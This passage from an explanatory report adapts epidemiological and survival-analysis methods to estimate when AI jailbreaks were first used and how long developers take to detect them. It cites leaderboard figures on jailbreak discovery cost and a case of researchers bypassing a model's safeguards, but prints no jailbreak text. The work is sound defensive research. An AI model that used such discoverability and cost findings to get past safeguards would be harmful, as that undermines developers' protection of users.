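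For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations worked, compared with about three in four of the expert's combinations. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of web searching. If a researcher reported one of these jailbreaks in July, someone had probably used something similar before.

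The same summary claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5. However, the $58 in the full report is for a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 combinations was universal for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI's cost estimates are for an attacker who has its tools, and its tests leave out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. In a check against human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted the working jailbreaks, which would make its cost estimates too high.

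Fable 5's result also applies only to its safeguards in mid-July. Anthropic had restored access to it on 1 July with a new classifier, so the test gives little information about the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed in June. Their technique was also narrow. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, so a model can do well on the leaderboard and still have narrow jailbreaks that are easy to find.

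A more serious problem for dating is that these measurements all give the effort needed to find any working jailbreak, not a particular one. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so even on a model where one in 16 works, two people searching at random are very unlikely to find the same combination. They are more likely to find members of the same family, which is another reason for a developer to date the family as well as the exact text.

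A developer can measure more directly how hard its own jailbreak was to find. It can ask the finder how many hours the search took and whether the idea came from a public source. It can then give the same model and safeguards to a few testers who haven't seen the report, and time how long they take to find any jailbreak in the same family. Testers who know that a jailbreak exists will probably search harder than the public did, so their times are likely to underestimate how long the public took.

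How hard a jailbreak is to find is better evidence of when it was first used than of how long it went undetected. More people find an easy jailbreak soon after release, so its first use is earlier. But more people also post or report it, which tends to make detection earlier too, so the lag between the two isn't always long. A difficult jailbreak may have a single user who goes unnoticed for months.

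### Discoverability in two severity scales

Two recent scales for rating jailbreaks include a score for how easy a jailbreak is to find. Anthropic's draft, published in July 2026 after it redeployed Fable 5, rates cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It adds up scores for the capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, the range of tasks it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and its discoverability.

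The discoverability score depends on both difficulty and secrecy. A technique gets the full score if it is public or "so easy to find that it might as well be public", and zero if it is confidential or needs months of specialist work. An easy jailbreak that a researcher has reported privately could therefore get either score. Anthropic has a good reason to consider confidentiality, because it affects how soon attackers could get the technique. But one reporter's discretion is not evidence of whether other people had already found it. A developer that wants to use the score to estimate dates should record difficulty and confidentiality separately.

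The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the framework also rates cyber jailbreaks on four factors, and that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* says each factor is scored from zero to three. For ease of discovery, zero means an attacker would need a great deal of paid model use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and three means anyone can look up the technique and use it. This factor is closer to what dating needs, since it is mostly about cost and access.

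Neither scale has a score for prior use. A jailbreak that criminals have used for six months can get the same rating as one a researcher found yesterday and nobody else has tried. Anthropic allows a final rating above the calculated one, and prior use could be a reason for that, but the company doesn't list it among its examples.

Both scores also describe a jailbreak at the time of the rating. A technique that took months to find gets the top score for ease of discovery once somebody posts it, although few people could have had it before then. In the invented case, a rating made on the day of detection would be at or near the top because the text was already on Reddit. To judge whether anyone was likely to have had the jailbreak in March or April, the developer should rate it as it was before 28 May, the date of the earliest known message that shared it.

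## Working back from the growth in use to a starting date

A developer can use logs, posts and reports to date only the uses of a jailbreak that left a record. Epidemiologists often have the same problem, because a new disease has usually been spreading for some time before doctors recognise it. They estimate when it started from later data, such as how quickly cases grew. A developer can try the same methods on a jailbreak, but the assumptions behind them may not hold.

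### Back-calculation

Back-calculation means inferring when events began from later counts and the known delay between them. Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence*, credit it to the statisticians Brookmeyer and Gail, who devised it for HIV in the 1980s. Untreated HIV typically causes no obvious symptoms for 8 to 11 years, so the AIDS cases that doctors diagnose in one year come from infections spread over many earlier years. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, set out the mathematics. In daily form it is

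expected diagnoses on day *t* = Σ (new infections on day *s*) × (chance of a delay of *t* − *s* days), summed over every day *s* up to *t*

Epidemiologists know the number of diagnoses and take the delays between infection and diagnosis from separate studies of patients. They then look for the numbers of infections that best explain the diagnoses.

For a jailbreak, an account starting to use it could count as an infection, and the developer flagging that account could count as a diagnosis. Suppose the developer flags 10% of accounts in the week they start, 30% a week later, 40% after two weeks and 20% after three. In four successive weeks it flags 1, 5, 14 and 30 accounts.

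| Week | Accounts flagged that week | Estimated new users that week | Of these, flagged by the end of week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 40 | 16 |
| 4 | 30 | 80 | 8 |

The one account flagged in week 1 should be 10% of that week's new users, so there were about ten. Three of the five accounts flagged in week 2 come from those ten. The other two are 10% of the new users in week 2, which makes 20, and later weeks are calculated the same way. The developer has flagged 50 accounts in total, and the calculation suggests that another 100 are using the jailbreak unnoticed.

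The estimate for week 4, the last week, is much less reliable than the others because the developer has flagged only about 8 of the 80 new users. Users from earlier weeks account for 22 of that week's 30 flags, and the calculation multiplies the remaining 8 by ten. Chance could easily have made the count 25 or 35 instead of 30, which would change the estimate to 30 or 130 new users. The early weeks are easier to check against later counts. Two flags in week 1 would have implied 20 new users, but those users alone should have produced six flags in week 2, more than the developer saw.

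Sun and colleagues note that estimates for the recent period become steadier once an epidemic has lasted many years. Most jailbreaks have a much shorter history, so the poorly estimated period may cover much of the time since first use.

The result also depends heavily on the delays. When antiretroviral drugs lengthened the time from infection to AIDS, epidemiologists could no longer rely on the old figures and had to extend the method. A developer changes its delays whenever it updates a classifier. It could use a different set of delays for each period, but it would have to measure them on accounts whose date of first use it knows.

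### Extrapolating growth

A simpler method uses only the number of uses and how fast it is growing. If *N* is the number of uses found on the day of detection, *r* the recall of the search and *d* the doubling time in days, then

days since there was one use a day = *d* × log₂(*N* / *r*)

In the invented case, suppose the developer finds 64 uses on 30 June and use has been doubling every five days. Halving 64 six times gives one, so there was one use a day 30 days earlier, on 31 May. If the search finds only 80% of uses, there were really 80 on 30 June, and the figure becomes 31.6 days. Here are the results for other values:

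| Doubling time | Search finds every use | Search finds 80% | Search finds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 24 days | 25.3 days | 37.3 days |
| 5 days | 30 days | 31.6 days | 46.6 days |
| 8 days | 48 days | 50.6 days | 74.6 days |

The estimated starting date hardly changes if the developer misses a fifth of the uses, but it is sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. The developer might have calculated a doubling time of five days after finding 16 uses on 20 June and 64 on 30 June. If it had found 20 on 20 June, the doubling time would be about six days and the starting date would move back to 25 May.

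The flagged conversation shows the jailbreak working on 14 May, 47 days before detection and 17 days before the extrapolated date. The extrapolation therefore estimates when use became regular. Stopping it at one use a day is also arbitrary. If the developer follows the same curve further back, the expected number of earlier uses falls to one at about 44 days before detection. That is close to 47, but at such low numbers the dates depend on the choices of a few people, which a smooth curve can't predict.

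Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024) use a fuller version of the method for COVID-19 in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*. They simulate epidemics that start with one infected person, drawing at random how many others each patient infects and which infections doctors detect. They keep the simulations whose daily case counts resemble the real ones, and measure how long each took to reach the last known case. Using 3,072 cases in Wuhan, they estimate that the first infection occurred on 28 November 2019, with a 95% range of 2 November to 9 December. In tests on simulated epidemics with a known start, their median estimate was within two or three days of the true date.

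The researchers had to supply the chance of detecting an infection, which they took from earlier studies as 15% for Wuhan, and the average number of people each patient infects. They counted only epidemics that took hold, so their estimate leaves out earlier infections that spread no further. A similar estimate for a jailbreak would leave out someone who used it in March and told nobody.

### Optimal linear estimation

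Optimal linear estimation estimates the date of an unseen first event from the spacing of the earliest known ones, without a growth rate or a list of delays. Conservation scientists developed it to estimate, from a species' last sightings, when it died out. A bird seen every few weeks until 1900 and never again probably died out soon afterwards, but one whose last few sightings were decades apart could have survived much longer.

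Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021), in *Dating first cases of COVID-19*, applied the method in reverse, treating the earliest known cases as sightings. For each country they used the first five to ten days with a reported case. They counted several cases on one day as one sighting, because they couldn't tell whether those cases were related. They estimated that the first case in China occurred on 17 November 2019, with a 95% limit of 4 October. The median estimate across countries was only 4.2 days before the first verified case.

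To apply the method to a jailbreak, the developer lists the *k* earliest days with a known success as days before detection, so that *T*₁ is the earliest and largest. The estimate is a weighted sum of these numbers, *a*₁*T*₁ + *a*₂*T*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*T*ₖ, with weights that add up to one. The weights depend on a shape value, *v*, which measures how the gaps between records change:

*v* = 1/(*k* − 1) × Σ ln[(*T*₁ − *T*ₖ) / (*T*₁ − *T*ᵢ₊₁)], for *i* from 1 to *k* − 2

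Software then finds the weights that should give the smallest error for that value of *v*. Suppose the five earliest days in the invented case are 14 May, 28 May, 3 June, 5 June and 6 June. Then *v* = ¼ × [ln(23/14) + ln(23/20) + ln(23/22)], which is about 0.17, and the weights are as follows.

| Date | Days before detection | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 47 | 1.974 | 92.8 |
| 28 May | 33 | 1.044 | 34.5 |
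| 3 June | 27 | 0.892 | 24.1 |
| 5 June | 25 | 0.802 | 20.0 |
| 6 June | 24 | −3.712 | −89.1 |
| Estimate | | | 82.3 |

The estimated date of first use is 9 April, 82 days before detection. It falls 35 days before the earliest known use because the gaps between records widen towards the start. The 95% limit is about 300 days before detection, long before the model existed, so the release date is still the only useful limit on how early first use could have been.

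A single record, the flagged conversation, accounts for much of the 82-day estimate. Without it, and with 7 June as the fifth day, the estimate would be only 46 days. Roberts and colleagues test whether an unusually early case belongs with the others by comparing the gap after it with the later gaps, each multiplied by its place in the sequence. Here the first gap is 14 days and the weighted later ones come to 2×6 + 3×2 + 4×1 + 5×1 = 27. The chance of a first gap at least this large is (1 − 14/41)⁴, or about 19%. They drop a case when the chance is below 10%, so the developer would keep this one. In Italy, dropping one early case moved their estimated start from 1 January to 20 February 2020.

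The method has also given a start date that proved too late. It estimated 19 January 2020 for France, with a 95% limit of 4 January, but doctors who went back through hospital records found a patient from 27 December. The estimate for China relied on early case data that others later corrected, and Jijón and colleagues report that using the corrected data changed both the date and its limit substantially.

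In the invented case, the developer had also deleted its ordinary logs from before 31 May. The gaps in May could be wide because few records survived, even if people were using the jailbreak every day, and the method would then give too early a date. The estimate of 9 April is a good reason to search flagged conversations from early April, but it's too weak for the developer to report as the date of first use.

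### Dating by lineage

Biologists can estimate when related viruses or species last shared an ancestor by comparing their genes. Copies of a gene pick up changes and pass them on, so two copies with the same unusual change probably inherited it from the same source. Biologists group copies by their shared changes to build a family tree. If changes build up at a known rate, the number of differences between two branches shows how long ago they separated.

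Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) applied this to copied text in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, building a family tree for 33 chain letters that people had photocopied and retyped. They could often work out the order of changes without any dates. For example, a sum of money appeared in the letters as $775,000, $7,755,000 and $7,755. They judged that the sum was more likely to have changed in that order than with $7,755 second, because that order requires simpler typing errors.

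Calculating a date takes one more step. Suppose two variants of a jailbreak, used 47 and 33 days before detection, differ by ten changes, and each line of copies gains a change every four days. The two lines then have 40 days of change between them. If *A* is the age of their common ancestor in days before detection,

(*A* − 47) + (*A* − 33) = 40

so *A* is 60 and the ancestor dates from 1 May. If changes come twice as often, the answer is 50 days, and if they come half as often it is 80.

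This method works only if prompts change at a steady rate that the developer knows. The best evidence on copied text comes from Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), who traced thousands of messages that Facebook users had copied and pasted, some with edits, in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*. One message about health care changed in 11% of copies, and each message's rate of change generally stayed constant over time. But the rate is per copy, not per day. At 11%, ten changes represent about 90 rounds of copying, which could take a weekend or a year. The chain letters probably changed even less regularly, since Bennett and colleagues think people mostly retyped them when the photocopies became too faint to read.

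Malware is probably a closer comparison, because its writers also change it to avoid detection. In *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) built a tree of 103,883 malware samples from 538 families. For closely related pairs, the tree's order matched the order of the years in which the samples were first submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, 87% of the time, compared with about 50% for random ordering. But some families changed more than ten times as fast as others, so a rate measured on one would give badly wrong dates for another. The study also tested only the order of samples and didn't estimate when their common ancestors appeared.

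A tree also requires each variant to have a single parent, but people who write jailbreaks can combine parts of several prompts. Even among chain letters, one seems to combine two earlier versions. Adamic and colleagues found two Facebook messages that users had merged more than two years after both had appeared. Amalan and colleagues list code borrowed from several sources as a limitation of their own tree.

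A search of research papers found no attempt to date a jailbreak by tracing the lineage of its variants, though one may exist. The nearest study of prompts, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), built 24,291 trees of edited story requests from public chatbot logs. It grouped prompts that shared enough three-word sequences, sorted each group by time, and linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one. A developer could use the same procedure to order the known variants of a jailbreak. But the earliest prompt in a group automatically becomes the root of its tree, so the procedure can't show that an older one existed.

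Deshmukh and colleagues also found similar prompts coming from different internet addresses. They treated these as one person using several networks, although some could have come from people sharing a prompt. A developer tracing a jailbreak would have to distinguish the two, because only sharing shows that the jailbreak had spread.

Even if the date for the common ancestor is correct, first use may have been earlier, because the inventor may have used drafts that nobody copied. Jijón and colleagues found a similar gap for the Alpha variant of COVID-19, estimating that the first infection occurred about a week before the date a genetic study gave for the common ancestor. With jailbreaks the error can also go the other way, because the text can be older than the model. In the invented case, someone used a variant against the developer's previous model on 20 January. If the later variants descend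 from it, their lineage began before the current model's release on 1 March.

### Where the assumptions fail for jailbreaks

People usually pass on an infection without meaning to, but someone who has a jailbreak can choose to keep it private, as the Discord users in Shen and colleagues' study tried to do. If one person uses a jailbreak twice a week from March to June, use doesn't grow, so the developer can't extrapolate back to a starting date from growth. Optimal linear estimation can still work when use is flat, as long as enough early records survive.

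Use can also jump when someone posts a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues describe a process in which people first discover jailbreaks and only later adopt them at scale. In the invented case, use doubled every five days to reach 64 a day on 30 June. That implies two uses a day on 5 June, when the Reddit post appeared, so the growth could have begun with that post. The logs cover every day from 31 May. If the same growth had already been under way, the search should have found three or four uses between 31 May and 2 June, but it found none. With that growth, the chance of finding none is about 3% if people used the jailbreak independently. Growth therefore probably hadn't started by the extrapolated date of 31 May.

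One person can also produce many uses. If 61 of the 64 uses on 30 June came from one automated script, only four accounts used the jailbreak that day. With the same doubling time, the estimated start would be ten days earlier instead of 30. Counting accounts is usually better than counting requests, although one person can open several accounts. Counting each day only once, as Roberts and colleagues did, also limits the effect of a busy script.

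Finally, a model update can restart the growth. Suppose an update on 15 June stops the jailbreak, somebody rewords it, and people who used the old version switch to the new one. Use might double every two days because those people already know how the jailbreak works. Extrapolating back from 64 uses would give a start on 18 June, 35 days after the flagged conversation. Counting uses of the whole jailbreak family helps the developer notice that the growth is a recovery. Jijón and colleagues use only short periods of data so that their rates stay roughly constant. A developer could similarly fit growth only between one update and the next, but that may leave too few days to measure a doubling time.

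## Estimating typical lags from many jailbreaks when some dates are missing

A developer that has detected many jailbreaks can estimate how long it usually takes to notice one. It can use this typical lag to judge how well its monitoring works, and as a starting estimate for a new jailbreak whose early logs are gone. But the lags it knows exactly tend to be the short ones, because long lags can begin before the oldest surviving logs. The longest may belong to jailbreaks that the developer hasn't noticed yet.

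Medical statisticians developed methods for both problems, and software researchers have borrowed some of them. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) lists several software studies that use these methods, including one that measured the time until someone published an exploit for a vulnerability. The jailbreak examples below use invented numbers because no discovery lags have been published.

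### What a partly known lag contributes

Suppose a developer keeps 30 days of logs and finds people already using a jailbreak on the oldest day. The date of first use is left-censored, because it lies at an unknown point before the logs begin. An earlier first use means a longer lag, so the lag is right-censored, meaning it is known only to be more than 30 days. Some writers use the terms differently. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), a study of how long coding errors survive in the Linux operating system, calls a lifetime left-censored if the error was already there when the records began.

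To use incomplete lags, the developer chooses a formula for how lags are distributed and calculates how probable each piece of evidence is under it. Let *f*(*l*) be the probability density at a lag of *l* days, which for whole days is roughly the chance of a lag of that length, and *S*(*l*) the chance that a lag is longer than *l* days.

| What the developer knows | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
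| The lag is *l* days | *f*(*l*) | 12 days |
| The lag is more than *l* days | *S*(*l*) | More than 30 days |
| The lag is between *a* and *b* days | *S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*) | Between 47 and 121 days |

The last row is interval-censored. Its example is the invented jailbreak first used between 1 March and 14 May. If 23% of lags exceed 47 days and 2% exceed 121, the chance of a lag between 47 and 121 days is 21%. When only an upper limit is known, the same calculation applies with *a* set to zero. The Fable 5 jailbreak, with a lag of at most three days for the public model, would contribute 1 − *S*(3).

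If the jailbreaks are independent, multiplying their terms gives the likelihood, the probability of all the evidence under the chosen formula. The best estimate is the version of the formula with the largest likelihood.

Strictly, even a lag of 12 days is an interval, because the dates are accurate only to the day. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends always allowing for this imprecision. Doing so makes little difference to lags of several weeks, but it matters when many lags are only a day or two.

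### Ten invented lags

Suppose a developer with a 30-day retention window has detected ten jailbreaks. Six have known lags of 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 26 days, and the other four were already in use when the logs began.

The simplest approach is to drop those four and average the rest, which gives 74 ÷ 6 = 12.3 days, but this leaves out the longest lags. Charniga and colleagues point out that dropping right-censored cases has the same effect as never having seen them, and makes the typical delay look too short.

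Counting each of the four as exactly 30 days gives (74 + 120) ÷ 10 = 19.4 days. This still underestimates the average lag, because all four lags were longer than 30 days. It is, however, a correct average of how many of a jailbreak's first 30 days of use pass before the developer detects it.

An exponential model allows for the missing time. It assumes that the developer has the same chance of detecting a jailbreak on every day it remains undetected. If the mean lag is *m*, then *f*(*l*) = (1/*m*)e^(−*l*/*m*) and *S*(*l*) = e^(−*l*/*m*). Multiplying six terms of the first kind by four of the second gives

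likelihood = (1/*m*)⁶ × e^(−194/*m*)

The 194 is the sum of the known lags and the four 30-day minimums. The likelihood is largest when *m* = 194 ÷ 6 = 32.3 days. The developer has records of 194 days of use across these jailbreaks, and six of the lags ended within those records, which is one detection for every 32.3 days. With only six known lags, the 95% range for the mean is wide, from about 15 to 72 days.

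The exponential model can be badly wrong about long lags. A log-normal model, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, allows a few jailbreaks to last much longer. It fits these ten lags about as well, but its mean is 45 days instead of 32. The median, the time by which the developer has detected half of the jailbreaks, differs much less, at 21 days for the log-normal model and 22 for the exponential. The median falls within the range of lags that were measured, while the mean depends on how far beyond 30 days the four long lags went, which can't be determined from the logs.

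### The Kaplan–Meier curve

A developer can also estimate the median without choosing a formula. The standard method comes from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), which covered medical follow-up and tests of how long products last. The method goes through the known lags from shortest to longest and tracks the estimated share of jailbreaks still undetected. At each lag, it calculates what fraction of the jailbreaks undetected until then were detected at that lag, and reduces the estimated share by that fraction.

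| Lag | Undetected until then | Detected at that lag | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 days | 9 | 1 | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 |
| 8 days | 8 | 1 | 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7 |
| 12 days | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
| 20 days | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 |
| 26 days | 5 | 1 | 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4 |

The curve reaches one half at day 20, so the estimated median lag is 20 days. It stays at 0.4 from day 26 to day 30 and can't be estimated beyond that. The median is imprecise because there are only ten jailbreaks. At day 20, the 95% range for the share still undetected is about 19% to 81%, so the true median could be as short as five days or longer than the window.

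The multiplication isn't necessary here. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* notes that if no case drops out before a given day, the estimate is the observed proportion of survivors. Five of the ten lags were longer than 20 days, so the estimate for day 20 is one half.

The method becomes useful when retention windows differ. Suppose the developer detects an eleventh jailbreak in a product whose logs it keeps for only ten days, and knows only that the lag was more than ten days. That jailbreak counts as undetected at days 3, 5 and 8, and then drops out of the calculation. The curve is at 0.52 on day 20 and doesn't fall below one half until day 26, so adding this one incomplete lag moves the median by six days.

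This assumes that the length of the window is unrelated to the length of the lag, an assumption that Kaplan and Meier warned "deserves careful scrutiny". Developers have reason to doubt it, because a developer that stores little data from some customers probably also has fewer chances to notice misuse there, so those lags may be longer than average. If they are, assuming they are typical makes the estimated curve too low.

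The six known lags are exact only if the search missed no earlier uses. For the 26-day lag, only four earlier days of logs remain, and if the search might have missed an earlier use, the lag is at least 26 days. If all ten lags were only minimums like this, the Kaplan–Meier curve would never fall, and the exponential estimate would require dividing by zero.

### Turnbull's estimator for intervals

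The Kaplan–Meier method can't handle a lag known only to lie between 47 and 121 days, but the exponential model can. Adding this jailbreak to the original ten raises the model's estimated mean from 32.3 to 38 days. Charniga and colleagues advise against replacing the interval with its midpoint, 84 days, because this can bias the result. Here the midpoint would raise the mean to 39.7 days, a small error because only one lag is an interval.

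*The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data* (Turnbull, 1976) gives a method that works for any mixture of exact, censored and interval-censored lags without assuming a formula for their distribution. The method divides each uncertain case among the ranges it could belong to, in proportion to how common those ranges seem to be, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing.

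Take six jailbreaks whose dates are known only roughly:

| Jailbreak | Lag |
|---|---|
| A | 1–30 days |
| B | 1–30 days |
| C | 1–60 days |
| D | 31–60 days |
| E | 31–120 days |
| F | 61–120 days |

The developer first assumes that a third of all lags fall in each of three ranges: 1–30, 31–60 and 61–120 days. Jailbreak C could be in either of the first two ranges and E in either of the last two, so each counts as half a case in both of its possible ranges. The three ranges then have 2.5, 2 and 1.5 of the six cases. The developer replaces the original thirds with these shares and uses them to divide C and E again.

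| Round | 1–30 days | 31–60 days | 61–120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After round 1 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| After round 2 | 42.6% | 33.6% | 23.8% |
| Final | 42.6% | 33.9% | 23.5% |

By this estimate, 57% of lags are longer than 30 days and 23.5% are longer than 60. Turnbull proved that the shares converge to the values with the highest likelihood.

The estimate doesn't show where lags fall within a range, and sometimes more than one set of shares fits the data equally well. If every jailbreak whose lag could fall in the middle range could also fall in the longest one, and vice versa, the data would determine only the combined share of the two ranges.

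Free software can do these calculations. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data* (Belzile, 2026) applies one such package to a published set of 31 interval-censored times from AIDS research. All the estimated probability falls into five short ranges, even though many of the intervals were very wide and 13 had no upper limit. A developer with a few dozen roughly dated jailbreaks can expect a similarly coarse curve.

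### Jailbreaks that are missing from the data

All these estimates also leave out the jailbreaks that the developer hasn't detected yet. Statisticians call this right truncation.

*Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) explains that observed lags are right truncated when cases are found only at the second of two events and the date of the first is worked out afterward. For jailbreaks, the first event is first use and the second is detection. *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for such data, explains that this usually happens because nobody can identify the cases when they start.

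Suppose a developer released a model 90 days ago, people have started using new jailbreaks at a steady rate since then, and the true mean lag is 90 days. Under the exponential model, a jailbreak first used on release day has had a 63% chance of being detected by now. One first used 30 days ago has had a 28% chance, and one first used ten days ago about 11%. Overall, the developer has detected about 37% of the jailbreaks, and their lags average only about 25 days. Good logs don't fix this, because the average is less than a third of the true mean even if every recorded date is exact.

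The size of the error depends on the age of the model. Here is the same calculation for models of different ages, always with a true mean lag of 90 days:

| Time since release | Share of jailbreaks detected | Average lag of those detected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15% | 9 days |
| 90 days | 37% | 25 days |
| 180 days | 57% | 43 days |
| 365 days | 76% | 63 days |

A developer who compared a month-old model with a year-old one would conclude that it had become much faster at detecting jailbreaks, even if the models differed only in age.

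In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020), Overton and colleagues used 65 early cases to estimate how long COVID-19 takes to cause symptoms. Correcting for truncation raised the estimated mean from 3.49 days to 4.69, and the estimated chance of taking longer than 14 days from 0.06% to 0.75%. The effect on long lags is relevant to jailbreaks because those lags matter most to the developer.

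Truncation causes a larger error when the number of cases is growing, because more of them are recent. Charniga and colleagues cite simulations in which ignoring it cut the estimated mean delay by up to half in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays. The error in the invented example is larger because the mean lag is as long as the whole observation period.

### The correction

A detected jailbreak could enter the data only if its lag was no longer than *c*, the number of days from its first use to the day of the analysis. The developer therefore divides its term in the likelihood by the chance of having detected it by now:

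corrected term = *f*(*l*) / *F*(*c*)

where *F*(*c*) = 1 − *S*(*c*), the chance that a lag is no longer than *c*. In the example, *F*(30) is 0.28, so each detected jailbreak that started 30 days ago stands for about three and a half that started then, most of them still undetected. Turnbull's method can make the same adjustment. He calls the unseen cases "ghosts", and his procedure adds the expected number of them in each round before working out new shares.

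The same division works for intervals, with *S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*) replacing *f*(*l*) in the numerator. But if the date of first use is uncertain, so is *c*, and the developer needs a method that estimates both. Charniga and colleagues recommend one that treats the exact times of both events as unknowns, although it can perform poorly when growth is very fast and delays are long.

*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) compares this correction with one that also assumes a pattern for when cases began, such as steady or exponential growth. The extra assumption makes the estimate more precise. In the paper's calculations, leaving it out lost as much precision as discarding up to a third of the sample. But a wrong assumption about growth can distort the result, and developers rarely know how quickly people are inventing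 new jailbreaks.

The correction also needs far more data than a developer is likely to have. Suppose it has detected 37 jailbreaks in the 90 days since release, and knows that they began at a steady rate. Here is the average lag it should expect to see for different true means:

| True mean lag | Share detected within 90 days of release | Average lag of those detected |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 57% | 21 days |
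| 90 days | 37% | 25 days |
| 180 days | 21% | 28 days |
| Extremely long | Close to zero | 30 days |

If the true mean lag rose from 45 to 180 days, the observed average would rise by only a week, and it can never go much above 30 days however slow detection is. By chance alone, the average of 37 lags would often be three days higher or lower than 25. An average of 28 days would imply a true mean of roughly 300 days, while an average of 22 would imply roughly 50.

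### Working backwards from the longest lags

Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, found a way to correct for truncation without assuming a formula for the distribution of lags. They studied people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. The total number infected was unknown because researchers had records only of those who had gone on to develop AIDS. They measured time backwards, from AIDS to infection, which let them use an adapted Kaplan–Meier method.

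Suppose a developer released a model three months ago and sorts the 22 jailbreaks it has detected by month of first use and by lag:

| First use | Detected in the same month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Month 2 | 4 | 4 | Too early to know |
| Month 3 | 4 | Too early to know | Too early to know |

Of all 22 jailbreaks, 55% were detected in the same month, 36% a month later and 9% two months later. The reverse-time method instead starts with the longest lag. Only the ten jailbreaks from month 1 have had time for a two-month lag. Two of them had that lag, so the estimated share with a two-month lag is 20%.

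That leaves 80% for the shorter lags. Jailbreaks from months 1 and 2 have had time for a one-month lag. Of the 16 from those months with a lag of one month or less, half (eight) had a one-month lag. Splitting the 80% in half gives corrected shares of 40% for detection in the same month, 40% for a one-month lag and 20% for the longest lag.

In general, for each lag *j* the developer calculates

*G*ⱼ = (jailbreaks with a lag of exactly *j*) / (jailbreaks with a lag of *j* or less)

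counting only those that people first used at least *j* ago. The estimated share of lags no longer than *t* is then the product of (1 − *G*ⱼ) over every *j* longer than *t*. In the example, that is 0.8 for one month and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the same month.

The correction for the longest lags depends entirely on the oldest jailbreaks, which are usually few. One more two-month lag in month 1 would raise the 20% share to 27% and lower the other two shares. Seaman and colleagues suggest using a shorter maximum lag that enough cases have had time to reach. They did this with 304 people in the UK who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. The longest possible delay from symptoms to death was 64 days, but only two people had fallen ill early enough to have a delay that long, so the researchers cut the maximum to 31 days, which at least 20 people could have reached.

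This only works if the developer groups jailbreaks by date of first use, although grouping them by date of detection is more natural for a monthly report. Grouping by detection creates a different bias. When new jailbreaks are appearing faster and faster, most of those detected in a given month will be recent and so have short lags, and when new jailbreaks are becoming rarer, the lags will look too long. Methods exist to correct that bias too, but Charniga and colleagues warn against applying both corrections together because doing so overestimates the lag.

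### What the correction cannot recover

The reverse-time estimate covers only lags no longer than the time since the model's release. In the example, 20% of the jailbreaks that the developer detected within two months took two months to detect. If another 30 jailbreaks from month 1 were still in use and undetected, the table and the estimate would be the same. The data therefore put no upper limit on the number of longer lags. Lagakos and colleagues accordingly claim to estimate only the "identifiable aspects" of the distribution.

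A fitted exponential or log-normal curve continues past the end of the data, but its estimates for long lags come from the formula. Seaman and colleagues fitted two formulas to their COVID-19 sample, each in four ways. Among the 304 people in the sample, the average time from symptoms to death was 7.1 days, and only 2% took more than 30 days. The corrected estimates of the share taking more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%. For one formula, the estimated mean was 19 or 36 days, depending on whether the researchers estimated the epidemic's growth from their data or took the figure from an earlier study.

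A close fit doesn't show which formula is right. The two formulas gave similar curves for the first 31 days, where Seaman and colleagues could check them, but very different ones afterwards. Seaman and colleagues also warn that a population can contain a separate group with much longer delays, such as patients kept alive on ventilators. Private jailbreaks could be such a group. If developers take a year to notice them, the data from a three-month-old model will cover almost only posted jailbreaks, and no formula fitted to those will predict the delays for private ones.

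Waiting helps, because a model that has been out for a year can show lags of up to a year. It also helps to follow jailbreaks forward from a known start. For example, an outside researcher who finds a working jailbreak on a forum can record the date and check regularly whether the developer has fixed it. A jailbreak that still works is then censored instead of missing. But this method covers only posted jailbreaks, and it measures the time from posting to fix.

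### Where jailbreaks differ from patients

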